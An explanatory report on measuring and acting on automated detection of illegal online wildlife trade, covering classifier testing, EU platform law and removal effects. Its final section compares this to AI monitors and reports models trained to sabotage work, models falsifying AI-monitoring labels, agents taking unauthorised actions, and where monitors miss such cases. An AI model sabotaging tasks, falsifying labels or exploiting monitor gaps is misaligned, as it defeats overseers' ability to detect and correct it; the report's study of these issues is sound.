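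GI-TOC likewise accepts more error for some purposes than for others. Its handbook says that exploratory monitoring often benefits from recording weaker signals, as long as analysts label them as weak, while a referral to the police needs stronger verification. The same classifier can serve both purposes if each has its own threshold.

### When an "uncertain" band helps

A tool can also have two thresholds for a single purpose and give no answer when a score falls between them. The ivory-or-bone model from Tamosiunas and colleagues does this, and 27% of its test pictures fell between the thresholds. Leaving those out raised its precision for ivory from 0.68 to 0.82 and its recall from 0.75 to 0.85.

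The higher recall is misleading because it leaves out any ivory in the uncertain band. If the model was uncertain about ivory as often as about bone, it confidently recognised only about 62% of all the ivory (0.85 × 0.73). Precision did improve, but somebody has to check the pictures in the band.

An "uncertain" band helps when there is better evidence to consult. An expert could examine the photographs, or the site could ask the seller for a picture of the carving's base. If nobody follows up, marking a listing "uncertain" has the same effect as passing it. The band also has to be small enough to review. Reading 27% of 100,000 listings would take about 170 hours, but reading 27% of the 4,056 alerts from the middle threshold would take only seven. Such a model therefore makes more sense for listings that a cheaper filter has already flagged.

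The tool needs a similar band for legality, even when it has identified the item. GI-TOC recommends labels such as "possibly legal", "probably illegal" and "unclear", because a forced yes or no would often be a guess.

### How little a small test can show

A score from a sample is an estimate, and its uncertainty depends on the size of the sample. The phone app from Kulkarni and colleagues was right about 126 of 138 pictures, or 91.3%. For a share *p* out of *n* cases, a good 95% range is the Wilson interval, with *z* = 1.96:

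(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.913 and *n* = 138, this gives a range of 85% to 95%, so the app might be wrong about as few as one picture in 20 or as many as one in seven.

The ranges for smaller groups are much wider. The app was right on 15 of 21 non-wildlife objects, so its true error rate on such objects could be from 14% to 50%. If one object in 20 in a market came from an elephant, pangolin or tiger, only about 15% of the app's wildlife alerts would be right at the measured error rates.

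The LTS classifier has the same problem in a milder form. It wrongly flagged 15 of 399 irrelevant listings, so its true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3% to 6.1%. Even if nothing else changed, the 52% precision in the first table could be anywhere from about 41% to 65%.

A test of this size also can't show that a tool is good enough for very rare targets. To reach even 50% precision at a base rate of 0.34%, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.27%, with the same recall. If a classifier makes no errors on *n* cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A perfect result on 399 irrelevant listings would therefore only rule out rates above 0.75%. Showing 0.27% would take a perfect result on about 1,100 irrelevant listings, though these are easy to find.

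Altered copies of the same pictures, like those in the ivory model's test set, don't solve this. If the roughly 800 pictures were independent, the model's 81% accuracy on confident answers would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. But those answers come from only about 96 original pictures, so the margin is closer to eight points.

These ranges account only for random sampling error. They don't account for the difference between museum photographs and sellers' phone pictures, which could easily have a larger effect.

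### Building a sound test

A fair test has to resemble the tool's future work, in which the sellers, pictures and words will often be new. The easiest mistake is to set aside a random sample of the labelled listings, which puts the same sellers in both the training data and the test. Keeping all of a seller's listings in one or the other, as Mou and colleagues did with their ivory posts, prevents this. When the crawl hasn't captured sellers' names, matching phone numbers or repeated blocks of text can show which listings share a seller.

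Training and test data should also be split by date. Stringham's team collected advertisements from July to December 2019, so a tester could train a classifier on those from July to October and test it on those from the last five weeks. A random split lets the classifier learn from December's vocabulary before it sorts July's listings, which no working system can do. The difference between the scores from the random split and the date split would also give a first idea of how quickly the classifier goes out of date.

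The test listings must not be used to build the tool either. Barbosa and colleagues don't make clear whether their final test used the same labelled listings that LTS relies on to judge each new batch. If it did, the published scores are somewhat too high, because LTS had selected batches that improved its results on those listings. Choosing the alert threshold on the test listings also inflates the scores.

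Copied photographs are harder to keep on one side of the split than listings are. Kulkarni and colleagues removed identical images, but a dealer's photograph may reappear cropped, brightened or with a different watermark. A *perceptual hash* can find many such copies. It is a short string of bits computed from a picture, and it changes little when someone resizes or compresses the file. Two pictures with nearly the same string are probably versions of one photograph, and all versions should go on the same side of the split. Heavy cropping can still make a simple hash miss a copy, so a person should check the closest remaining pairs.

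An overall score can hide a tool's failure on one species or language, as the Philippine filter's results for animals and plants show. Scoring each group separately takes more data than most studies have. Tran and colleagues tested their models on 418 dark-web pages from a collection that was about 85% English. If the test pages had the same language mix as the full collection, about 20 were in Russian and three in Spanish, far too few for separate scores.

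The number of relevant listings needed to measure recall with a margin of error of *d* is roughly *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*². For a recall of about 80%, this is about 60 listings for a margin of ten percentage points and 250 for a margin of five. A test covering ten species in five languages would need at least 3,000 relevant listings to reach even the ten-point margin for every combination. Few teams could assemble that many, so it is more realistic to test the most important combinations and report the others as untested.

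The labels also need checking. One person classified over 90% of the posts in the Philippine study, which keeps the labels consistent, but a misunderstanding by that person could affect the whole count. GI-TOC recommends having a second analyst review a sample and letting analysts mark a case as uncertain.

### Testing a tool already in use

To estimate a tool's recall once it is running, reviewers need to check a random sample of the listings it didn't flag. At a base rate of 5%, the LTS classifier would leave 92,430 of the 100,000 listings unflagged. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 of these, which takes about six hours, and finds 11 animal products. Applying that rate to all the unflagged listings gives about 1,000 missed listings and a recall of 80%, with a range of roughly 69% to 87%.

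Sampling unflagged listings to estimate how many relevant ones were missed works badly when targets are rare. At a prevalence of 0.34%, only about 71 of the 95,944 unflagged listings would be relevant, and a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them nearly half the time. Even after a sample with none, the detector could still have missed almost 290 relevant listings, which would put its recall below 50%.

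A better plan is to sample more heavily where misses are likely. The reviewer might read one in ten of the listings that scored just below the threshold and one in 200 of those that scored lower. Each miss in the first group counts as ten and each miss in the second as 200. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the reviewer picks at random within each group. A single miss found in the lower-scoring group can still change the estimate a lot, and well-disguised listings are likely to be in that group.

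GI-TOC advises regular benchmark tests and a plan for detecting silent failures. It makes sense to run each test on both a fixed set of old listings and a fresh sample. If both scores drop, something in the software has probably broken or changed. If only the fresh score drops, the market has probably changed, and the classifier needs new examples.

About two new terms would appear between quarterly tests at the pace TRAFFIC recorded for ivory in China. The tests also have to be large enough to detect a change in recall. With 101 relevant listings, as in the LTS test, a recall of 79% has a margin of about eight points either way, so a fall to 72% could be due to chance.

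## Acting on alerts and measuring the effect on trade

An alert has no effect on trade until somebody acts on it. Suppose software flags this invented advertisement on a French classifieds site: "African grey parrot, hand-reared, eight months, all papers in order, €900." African greys are listed in CITES Appendix I, and EU law allows their sale only if the bird was born and bred in captivity and has its own certificate. The software has identified the species correctly, but the listing doesn't show whether the certificate exists.

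### From alert to outcome

GI-TOC's handbook recommends a single queue of alerts, sorted by risk, species, platform and place, with people making the decisions. For the parrot, a reviewer would check that the photograph shows an African grey and that the seller is really offering it. The reviewer would also search earlier records for the seller's phone number, and might conclude that the listing is "probably illegal" or "unclear". GI-TOC says the aim at this stage is to assess risk, and leaves the final legal judgment to others.

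| Outcome | What it does to the seller | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Takes down one advertisement | The seller can post it again |
| Warning | Explains the rule | The seller may learn what to hide |
| Account ban | Takes away reviews, contacts and other listings | The seller can open a new account |
| Referral to the police | May lead to a search or a prosecution | Police can pursue few cases |
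| Nothing | Leaves the listing up | The bird probably sells |

Some of these outcomes conflict. Removing a listing alerts the seller that somebody is watching, and the seller may delete other listings before the police have copied them. GI-TOC therefore advises monitors to consider when telling a platform would be counterproductive. A campaign group that has found one suspicious parrot listing loses little by reporting it, but a group that has linked forty parrots to one phone number should probably talk to the police first.

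GI-TOC also warns that many agencies and platforms won't act on every alert, because of legal thresholds, other priorities or a lack of staff. It suggests showing an agency a small sample of findings and asking what it can realistically pursue. Some countries have set up wildlife cyber-crime units, in which game wardens and police monitor platforms together with campaign groups. CITES (2024) lists these units as an example of good practice.

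### Evidence for a prosecution

A listing can disappear within minutes, so a reviewer has to save it before doing anything else. Rules of evidence differ between countries, but GI-TOC's handbook gives a sensible minimum:

- the exact web address, or the identifier of the group or channel;
- the date and time of the post, and separately the date and time when the analyst recorded it;
- a full screenshot that includes the surrounding page;
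- the original text, which a translation can't replace;
- a unique record number and a log of who collected, edited and reviewed the record.

The record should also separate what the analyst saw from what the seller claimed and what the analyst inferred. "Grey parrot in a cage" is an observation, "eight months old" is a claim, and "probably wild-caught" is an inference. A defence lawyer will look for places where a record mixes them up. A cryptographic hash of each saved file also helps, because this short code changes if anyone alters the file.

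Once police seize a phone, they need a similar record of everyone who handles it and its data. African Wildlife Foundation's *Technology, partnerships sharpen wildlife cybercrime investigations* describes training for Uganda Wildlife Authority officers in acquiring, storing and moving such evidence. INTERPOL's *Wildlife Crime Linked to the Internet* (2020) gives more detailed guidance, but INTERPOL restricts the full text to law enforcement.

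A screenshot can show that someone offered a parrot for sale, which in the EU can be an offence in itself if the seller has no certificate. Police need the platform's records, the seller's phone or the bird to establish who was using the account, whether the bird existed or where it came from.

### What EU law requires of platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, sets out what should happen when somebody reports the parrot listing. The details below come from the text the Council of the European Union (2022) published.

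Anyone can send the site a *notice*. The sender must give the listing's exact address, explain why the listing seems illegal, and normally include their name and email address and a statement of good faith. The site must confirm receipt, decide without undue delay and tell the sender what it decided. A notice can also remove the site's protection from liability for the listing, but only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". An advertisement for pangolin scales would probably meet that test, but one for a parrot with "all papers in order" might not.

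National regulators grant the status of *trusted flagger* to organisations with expertise in a type of illegal content. Platforms must handle trusted flaggers' notices first, but don't have to agree with them. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026) confirms that platforms remain responsible for checking whether the content is illegal. A flagger that sends many inaccurate notices can lose its status.

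If the site removes the listing, it must give the seller a *statement of reasons*. In this statement, the site must identify the law or site rule that the listing broke and disclose whether it used software to find the listing or make the decision. The seller has at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on that complaint, and the site can't leave it to software alone.

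The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't require a person to review a listing before its removal, so a site may let a classifier remove a parrot listing automatically. The site must involve a person only if the seller complains. Some sellers give up or don't understand the notice, so a site that estimates its error rate from successful complaints will miss some of its mistakes.

A seller who loses the complaint can go to court or to a certified dispute settlement body. That body normally decides within 90 days, or 180 in very complex cases, and charges the seller little or nothing. Its decision doesn't bind the platform. The process is also little help to a lawful breeder like Anna, the python seller from the earlier example, if the site bans live animals.

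Three other provisions bear on wildlife:

- Platforms must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable period and after a warning.
- Marketplaces must collect a professional trader's name, identity document and payment details. They keep these for six months after the trader leaves and then delete them, so a slow investigation may find nothing. Private sellers don't have to provide them.
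- Platforms must tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten a person's life or safety. A crime that threatens only pangolins doesn't trigger this duty.

Firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are exempt from several of these duties, including those on complaints, dispute settlement and priority for trusted flaggers. They still have to process notices and give reasons.

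### IFAW's first year as a trusted flagger

On 12 March 2025, IFAW's French branch became the first wildlife conservation organisation in the EU with trusted flagger status. By the end of the year, it had sent 16 notices covering 118 listings, according to IFAW's *2025 Annual Trusted Flagger Report*.

| Platform | Notices | Listings | Removed | Kept after review | No response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
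| Facebook | 8 | 48 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Milanuncios (Spain) | 2 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Paruvendu (France) | 4 | 21 | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| Marktplaats (Netherlands) | 1 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Leboncoin (France) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **16** | **118** | **87** | **16** | **15** |

The overall removal rate was 74%, but four of the five platforms removed either everything or nothing, so the rate depends mostly on how many notices IFAW sent to each platform. If IFAW had reported another hundred similar listings to Marktplaats with the same result, the rate would have been 40%.

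About 60% of the listings were for African grey parrots without any proof of legality or reference to a valid permit. The platform left 16 listings up after review, arguing that sellers had no obligation to show or mention CITES permits in their advertisements. The European Commission told IFAW in writing that offering an animal without the required certificate is illegal. That doesn't fully settle the dispute, because a seller may have a certificate and not show it, and the DSA doesn't require platforms to check. IFAW wants the Commission to issue guidance stating that a listing without acceptable proof is illegal. Software could then assess a listing's legality from the page alone.

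Until then, a removal shows only that a platform accepted a notice or found a breach of its own rules. The animal may have been legal, so the 74% doesn't measure IFAW's precision.

IFAW reported fewer than three listings a week and had no dedicated funding for the work. Meta's reporting portal limited the number of addresses in each notice and used links that expired. Leboncoin later said that its procedures hadn't been fully in place. Most platforms also have no reporting category for illegal wildlife trade, and some recorded removals only as breaches of their terms, so these cases are hard to find in the EU's public database of moderation decisions.

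Facebook's perfect score contrasts with its response to ordinary users. Gray and Haysom describe a test by the campaign group Avaaz, which found 129 posts offering endangered species in two days. Facebook appeared to have removed 13% without being asked. A week after Avaaz reported the rest through the normal interface, only 43% were gone. Facebook also rejected Gray and Haysom's own report of a group called "Pangolins & scales". The cases come from different years and involve different posts, but they suggest that a report's legal status can matter as much as its content.

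The EU's trusted flagger system is still being developed. Agence Europe's *European Commission seeks contributions on draft guidelines on trusted flaggers under DSA* reports that there are more than 70 trusted flaggers and that the Commission planned to adopt final guidelines in the second half of 2026. Platforms and other organisers ran similar voluntary schemes before the law existed, and often chose members by reputation. Radel-Cormann (2026), in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*, reports that a study for the Commission found 47 of these schemes, 31 of them run by platforms.

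### Voluntary action, and the law in the US and China

Most removals worldwide happen without trusted flaggers. WWF, TRAFFIC and IFAW launched the Coalition to End Wildlife Trafficking Online in 2018, and it now has 41 member companies with more than 50 platforms. The members share policies, train staff and improve their filters. They had reported blocking a total of 24.1 million prohibited listings and suspected sellers by 2024, and 63.3 million by the end of 2025. The coalition credits the increase largely to its members' new AI detection.

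In about a year, members reported 39 million more blocks, far more than in the previous six years combined. Better detection could explain the increase, but so could looser filters that catch more lawful listings, or sellers who repeatedly try to post the same thing. The total also combines listings with sellers. Simone Haysom told reporters that outsiders can't see which company removed what, and that there is no independent oversight (Mongabay, *Facebook is a hub for illegal wildlife trade, and that's by design*, 2026).

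The Coalition initially aimed to reduce illegal online wildlife trade by 80% by 2020. Nobody can check whether it succeeded, because there was no reliable baseline. Many member companies weren't recording wildlife removals separately in 2018.

Some results from individual companies are easier to interpret. eBay trained its first image model for a single wildlife product in 2023 and has since developed two more, one of which has led to hundreds of removals. That number is small compared with 63.3 million, but it covers a single tool on a single site.

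In the United States, action by platforms is mostly voluntary. Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from civil claims over what their users post. This protection can hold even after someone complains to the platform about a post. In *Caraccioli v. Facebook*, a man sued because the company had refused to remove private images of him that somebody else had posted, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his case in 2017. Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal charges, but Gray told Mongabay that prosecutors would have to show that Facebook knowingly took part in the crime. Courts in California and New Mexico have recently held Meta liable for harm to children's mental health, but it isn't clear that the same arguments would work in a case about parrot sales.

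China's Wildlife Protection Law is stricter on paper. It forbids online platforms from providing display or trading services for illegal wildlife sales, but enforcement has also relied on cooperation, such as TRAFFIC's regular reports to website managers.

### What AI Guardian's totals measure

Published figures cover several stages of this process for AI Guardian, the image tool from IFAW and Baidu. The earlier figures come from the Coalition, and the later ones from IFAW's *New digital portal empowers frontline investigators in the fight against wildlife cybercrime* (2026).

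| | End of 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Species covered | 34 | 34 |
| Average accuracy | 86% | 86.5% |
| Images screened | 430,000 | over 500,000 |
| Images identified as target wildlife | 40,000 | over 50,000 |
| Posts removed | 15,000 | over 18,000 |

These numbers are not enough to calculate the tool's precision, because neither source reports how many images it flagged wrongly. With 40,000 correct identifications, precision would be 80% if there were 10,000 wrong flags and 40% if there were 60,000, and both fit the published totals. Dividing 40,000 by 430,000 gives 9%, which is the share of screened images that the tool correctly identified as wildlife. If the tool worked well, that share mainly reflects how common wildlife was among the images people gave it.

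The 15,000 removals are posts and the 40,000 identified images are photographs, so the ratio between them, 38%, may not be the share of posts removed. If the average post had 2.7 identified photographs, the platforms removed every post. If each post had only one, the platforms left most posts up, perhaps because the sale was legal or the goods had already sold. The totals also don't show how many of these posts the platforms would have removed without the tool.

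The new portal lets investigators upload a picture and get an identification on a phone or computer. Access is by invitation, and the portal doesn't keep images or results after the user leaves the page. That protects privacy, but an investigator who needs the result as evidence has to save it separately.

### Volunteer spotters

The Coalition also trains volunteers, called Cyber Spotters, to find listings that software misses. WWF's Singapore office trains over 100 people each quarter. Across the programme, volunteers have reported tens of thousands of suspicious listings, along with hundreds of new search terms and evasion tactics.

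The new terms may be more useful than the listings, since a single term can help a filter find many more sellers. Volunteers can also understand jokes and local nicknames that weren't in a model's training data.

The programme uses volunteers' reports to train an AI model, which the Coalition hopes will eventually detect, compile and report listings by itself. GI-TOC advises keeping people in charge of judgment. These aims conflict most over new tricks, because the model learns the ones volunteers have already found. Ending the volunteers' work would therefore remove a main source of new examples.

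### Why a count of listings isn't a measure of trade

The best-known running count of advertisements comes from ECO-SOLVE, GI-TOC's monitoring programme, which produced the two-year Facebook data described earlier. By 30 April 2026, it had recorded 25,350 advertisements on 66 platforms in 23 languages, according to GI-TOC. The total has grown quickly as monitoring has expanded. GI-TOC (2025) reported that recorded advertisements rose 265% between one quarter of 2024 and the next, mostly because the network had added Thailand.

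Facebook's declining share of the count is harder to interpret. The last column below uses the difference between successive totals.

| Count up to | Advertisements | On Facebook | Facebook's share of those added since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 13,254 | 83.8% | – |
| 1 March 2026 | 21,904 | 74.4% | 60% |
| 30 April 2026 | 25,350 | 71.5% | 53% |

Sellers may be leaving Facebook, but it is at least as likely that the newer monitoring teams look in different places. For example, Mexico joined in July 2025, and its monitors often find sales in WhatsApp groups. To tell the two explanations apart, GI-TOC would have to compare only the countries, platforms and searches that it covered throughout.

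Advertisements also vary widely in how many items they offer. Business-to-business sites, where companies offer goods in bulk, accounted for 1% of ECO-SOLVE's advertisements but 41% of the items on offer. Those quantities are sellers' claims and may be exaggerated. Still, removing a thousand posts for single parrots could affect trade less than stopping one exporter of pangolin scales. These bulk sellers rarely use code words, so they are fairly easy to find.

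### Before and after a ban

Surveys that repeat the same searches give better evidence. *Impact of UK Ivory Act 2018* (Pimont and Castaño Martinez, 2023) reports two IFAW-commissioned surveys of online marketplaces, one in June 2021 and the other in early 2023, about eight months after the Act took effect.

| | Change in advertisements for ivory |
|---|---|
| All marketplaces | −66% |
| the-saleroom.com | −95% |
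| antiques-atlas.com | −91% |
| eBay | −27% |
| Etsy | −11% |

eBay and Etsy together grew from 33% of the advertisements to 75%. Taken with the overall fall, this means that advertisements on all the other sites dropped by about 87%. Those sites include antiques auctions, where most sellers had been able to offer old ivory lawfully until the Act. On eBay, sellers had been breaking the site's own ban since 2009, and a new law seems to have changed their behaviour much less. The Act therefore probably worked best on people who were inclined to obey it. Some of them may have been selling genuine antiques, so a 66% fall in advertisements doesn't mean a 66% fall in trade in poached ivory.

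The number of ivory pieces fell by 33% according to the summary, but by almost 71% according to the findings. The larger figure is more plausible, because a 33% fall would mean that the average advertisement offered twice as many pieces as before.

Pimont and Castaño Martinez also looked for signs that sellers had moved to social media. A survey in June 2023 found 110 advertisements there, many of them links to shops such as Etsy. They checked the 13 traders with the most advertisements and found social media pages for five, none with recent ivory. This is mildly reassuring, but they had no earlier social media survey to compare with and couldn't search closed groups.

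In the same project, IFAW reported 103 suspected ivory items to eBay. The company had already removed 36 of them, and 12 had sold. eBay then removed the other 55. The reports clearly added to eBay's own detection, although they came too late for about one item in nine.

Two surveys can't show what would have happened without a ban. *Systematic survey of the online trade in elephant ivory in Singapore* addressed this by counting new listings every week. A statistical model used the pattern before the ban on domestic ivory sales to predict the number of new listings in the weeks after it, and the actual number fell well below the prediction. The paper attributes a strong effect to the ban, but shopping sites were also removing listings and notifying users about the new law, so the study can't easily separate the law's effect from the effect of the sites' actions.

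TRAFFIC's work in China provides the longest record of the effect of removing advertisements. New advertisements for illegal wildlife products on the websites it monitored fell from more than 4,000 in March 2012 to about 1,500 a month from July and stayed near that level, EnviroNews Nigeria reported. TRAFFIC attributes the fall to the removal of advertisements and the blocking of code words. March was the peak, so some decline was likely anyway, but a chance peak wouldn't explain why the number stayed low for years. Those websites probably became worse places to sell ivory, but total ivory sales may not have fallen, because TRAFFIC also found sellers moving to social media, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Wildlife trade shifting from e-commerce to social media* (2015).

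### Reposting, new accounts and substitutes

The wildlife trade researcher Chris Shepherd doubts that removing a post ever makes anyone stop selling wildlife. He told Mongabay that traffickers quickly open new accounts and groups when Facebook closes the old ones. Gray and Haysom report that more than half of the animal-selling pages and groups were created after Facebook joined the Coalition.

Reposting also distorts the statistics. Suppose a dealer advertises one parrot, reposts the advert each time the platform removes it, and sells the bird on the fifth attempt. The platform has removed four of the five listings, an 80% removal rate, without preventing the sale. A monitor who counted listings would have recorded five parrots instead of one.

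Removals are more useful when they are fast and hard to undo. GI-TOC recommends that platforms, payment companies and couriers act together against confirmed sellers, using phone numbers and email addresses to link their accounts. A dealer can replace a marketplace account in minutes, but replacing a bank account and a phone number that regular customers know takes longer. Joint action would also do much more harm to someone wrongly identified as a trafficker, so it needs stronger evidence than the removal of a single post.

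Even then, removals reach only the public part of the trade. Buyers who have found a dealer through an advertisement can message the dealer directly next time. Messaging apps account for 7.7% of ECO-SOLVE's records, but monitors can see only the groups they can enter. If removals push regular customers into private chats, the public count will fall while sales continue. Removals could still reduce trade by making it harder for new buyers to find a dealer, but none of these studies measured that.

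Buyers may also switch species. Japan banned trade in a giant water bug, the Tokyo salamander and a small fish called the golden venus chub. *Banning Wildlife Trade Can Boost the Unregulated Trade of Threatened Species* used 11 years of online sales data to estimate how the bans affected sales of similar species that remained legal. Sales rose in all three groups, though the effect lasted more than a year only for water bugs. In the Environmental Change Institute's *Banning wildlife trade can increase trade of other threatened species*, Diogo Veríssimo, one of the researchers, said the impacts of such bans are largely unknown. A detector that looks only for the banned species would miss the increase in sales of similar ones, so its results would make the ban look successful.

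### Hübschle's case against relying on crackdowns

Annette Hübschle, a social scientist who wants local communities to have a larger role, argues that better enforcement and fewer platform loopholes won't be enough. In *Crackdowns alone won't stop online wildlife trafficking* (Gibson, 2026), she calls the online trade "not simply a technology problem that can be engineered away." The trade spreads across platforms faster than any one company or country can police it, and punitive responses can harm the people who live alongside the wildlife.

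Her main example is *Conophytum*, a group of small South African succulents that foreign collectors have sought since 2019. So many people began harvesting the plants that the black-market price fell by up to 99% in three years. Some harvesters moved on to other plants and to reptiles instead of stopping.

This is good evidence that people who need income will look for something else to sell, but weaker evidence about crackdowns, because the price collapsed from oversupply, not enforcement. A successful removal campaign could affect harvesters similarly by cutting off their buyers, but it might instead raise the price of whatever still reaches buyers.

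Hübschle wants communities to help design the response. Some in South Africa have proposed benefit-sharing schemes, which would give local people a share of the income from lawful use of the plants. Gibson describes these only as proposals and reports no results. The schemes would address a cause of the trade that filtering listings cannot, since harvesters with another source of income have less reason to supply the next seller.

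## What the case suggests about AI tools that oversee other AI systems

AI companies have a detection problem much like that of online marketplaces. Some people use their models for hacking, and the models themselves sometimes take unauthorised actions. Most activity is harmless, and there is far too much of it for people to read, so the companies use other models to read requests, answers and actions and to raise alerts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that an alert can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review, but warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are "poorly understood".

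These tools matter most where AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) work inside the companies that built them. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main oversight of such agents, and developers often build the monitors from their own internal models.

The wildlife case can suggest where to look for failures in AI monitors, but it isn't evidence that those failures occur. No study appears to have tested whether lessons from one field hold in the other.

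### Asking an AI assistant for a slow loris

One study covers both subjects. David Roberts, who also worked on the netsuke and code-word research, and Jason Nurse tested the safeguards that AI assistants apply to requests about threatened and illegally traded wildlife. *AI platforms offer promise in limiting the illegal wildlife trade* (Miller, 2026) summarises their paper, which appeared in *Conservation Biology*.

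The assistants did better than a standard Google search at preventing potentially illegal trade. Gemini did best, closely followed by DeepSeek, Grok and ChatGPT. Some assistants also told would-be buyers about the law. But doing better than a search engine is a weak test, since search engines are designed to find pages that match the request. The researchers also still came across links to sites that might be selling wildlife illegally.

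The safeguards were strongest for slow lorises, chimpanzees and tigers, and weakest for corals, tarantulas and orchids. Roberts considers the second group equally concerning and suggests that the models reflect how much attention each species gets online. That seems plausible. In the Philippine study described earlier, animals dominated the posts but plants made up 84% of the real offers. Some of the difference may be reasonable, because lawful sales are common for orchids and rare for chimpanzees, and an assistant that treated both alike would refuse to help many gardeners.

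Monitors for AI systems could easily have the same bias. One that does well at detecting misuse related to biological weapons, which companies test for heavily, may do much worse on a harm that few people write about. Each kind of harm needs its own score, just as each species does in wildlife detection.

### Rare cases and few reviewers

Rarity is the difficulty in wildlife detection that applies most directly to AI oversight. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at the AI company Anthropic that asks the company's model, Claude, to assess each conversation right after answering. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and needs only to read a short instruction and write a few words. On the model Claude Fable 5, the monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier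 had flagged, with a false positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, these rates would produce about 13 false flags for each correct one.

Companies monitor AI systems much as a wildlife team would monitor listings, by using a filter that needs little computing power to decide what goes to a more demanding one. *Probes* are small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model while it works. An Anthropic system uses a probe to screen all traffic, sends about 5.5% of it to a more demanding check and refuses 0.05% of all traffic, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026). Claude's self-assessment also includes a priority score for human reviewers, and it flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations.

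Some cases still need a person to read them. In another experiment in the January highlights, Anthropic trained three versions of a model to sabotage its work and mixed them with two normal ones. A human auditor using an automated tool classified all five correctly within two hours. The tool alone caught only the most blatant saboteur. For the other two, averages and summaries hid the incriminating transcripts until the auditor read them individually. If sabotage were rarer, an auditor would have to read more transcripts to find each incriminating one.

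AI developers have one big advantage over wildlife teams, because they can make their own rare cases. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a collection of 56 models with deliberately implanted hidden behaviours, which researchers can use to measure what an audit misses. A wildlife team can't create a comparable set of realistic ivory dealers. But implanted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that arises on its own, and the three saboteurs made no attempt to hide.

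### Labels that are guesses

The 78% in Zhang and colleagues' test measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't reveal harmful conversations that both tools miss. The small wildlife classifiers trained on GPT-4's labels had a similar weakness, though Barbosa's group at least tested them against experts' labels.

The 1% false positive rate has the opposite problem, because some of the "false" positives may be correct. A flag counts as wrong whenever the stronger classifier disagrees with it, yet Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified.

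Better labelling can't always help, because the text may not show whether a sale or request is legitimate. Anna, Ben and Carla posted identical python listings, and only Anna's sale was lawful. A security tester and an attacker can likewise ask a model the same question about a website's weaknesses, though only the tester has the owner's permission. A flag for a "potentially harmful" request, like a flag for a protected species, identifies the subject but not whether the activity is legal.

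Labels for an agent's own actions can be more certain. A log can show that an agent opened a file it had no permission to open, although the reason may remain a guess. But a model might also falsify labels deliberately, a risk with no parallel in the wildlife studies. Anthropic's blog lists case studies from July 2026 in which models from several developers misbehaved, including by falsifying AI-monitoring labels. Deliberate falsification would probably be more consistent than an LLM's unintentional mistakes, so a classifier trained on the labels would be more likely to copy it.

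### When the other side responds

Classifiers normally assume that new cases will resemble old ones. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, worked out what changes when people can respond to the classifier. Their model is a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant", which could be a marketplace and a seller:

1. The marketplace publishes a rule *f* that gives every possible listing +1 (accept) or −1 (reject).
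2. The seller, who starts with listing *x*, sees the rule and may change the listing to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*).

Suppose a seller changes a listing *x* into *y*, and the marketplace applies its detection rule *f* to the result. The seller's payoff is *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*), where *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of the change. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so the seller will make any change that gets a rejected listing accepted and costs less than 2. The marketplace's payoff is the probability that *f*(*y*) matches the truth about the original *x*. An ordinary test measures how often *f*(*x*) is right, before anyone has changed anything, so a rule that does well on that test can do badly once sellers change their listings.

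*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) has an example with a pass mark of 50 that can be adapted to wildlife listings. Suppose a marketplace scores reptile listings in whole points for evidence of captive breeding. Sellers who start with 50 or more points are lawful, and the rest aren't. Any seller will pay for up to two extra points.

| Starting score | Lawful? | Pass mark of 50 | Pass mark of 52 |
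|---|---|---|---|
| 47 or less | No | Rejected | Rejected |
| 48–49 | No | Accepted after adding points | Rejected |
| 50–51 | Yes | Accepted | Accepted after adding points |
| 52 or more | Yes | Accepted | Accepted |

The higher mark sorts everyone correctly, but lawful sellers with 50 or 51 points now have to pay for evidence they didn't need before. This can burden a small breeder, much as having to prove their identity can burden an AI user with a legitimate question about computer security.

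The two sides in this kind of conflict share some interests. A marketplace and a lawful breeder, for example, both want the breeder's listing to stay up. Hardt and colleagues say that early work on adversarial learning, including a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues, treated it as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They consider this a poor fit for their problem because both sides often want the same result.

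Hardt and colleagues' main result applies when each version of a listing can be scored by how much a seller gives up to post it, and a seller who switches to a higher-scoring version gives up only the difference. The marketplace can then do as well with a single cutoff on that score as with any other rule. The best rule leaves out anything a seller can change freely, even if it predicted illegal sales well before the rule was introduced. A netsuke seller can write "bone" with almost no effort, and could switch to "resin" if a filter blocked "bone". Photographs are better evidence because a seller who hides the carving's surface in them loses customers.

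Hardt and colleagues make the same point about spam, where a spammer who removes a link to malware defeats the purpose of the message. This suggests that tools overseeing AI agents should give more weight to what an agent does than to how it describes its work, since an agent can't copy a database without opening it.

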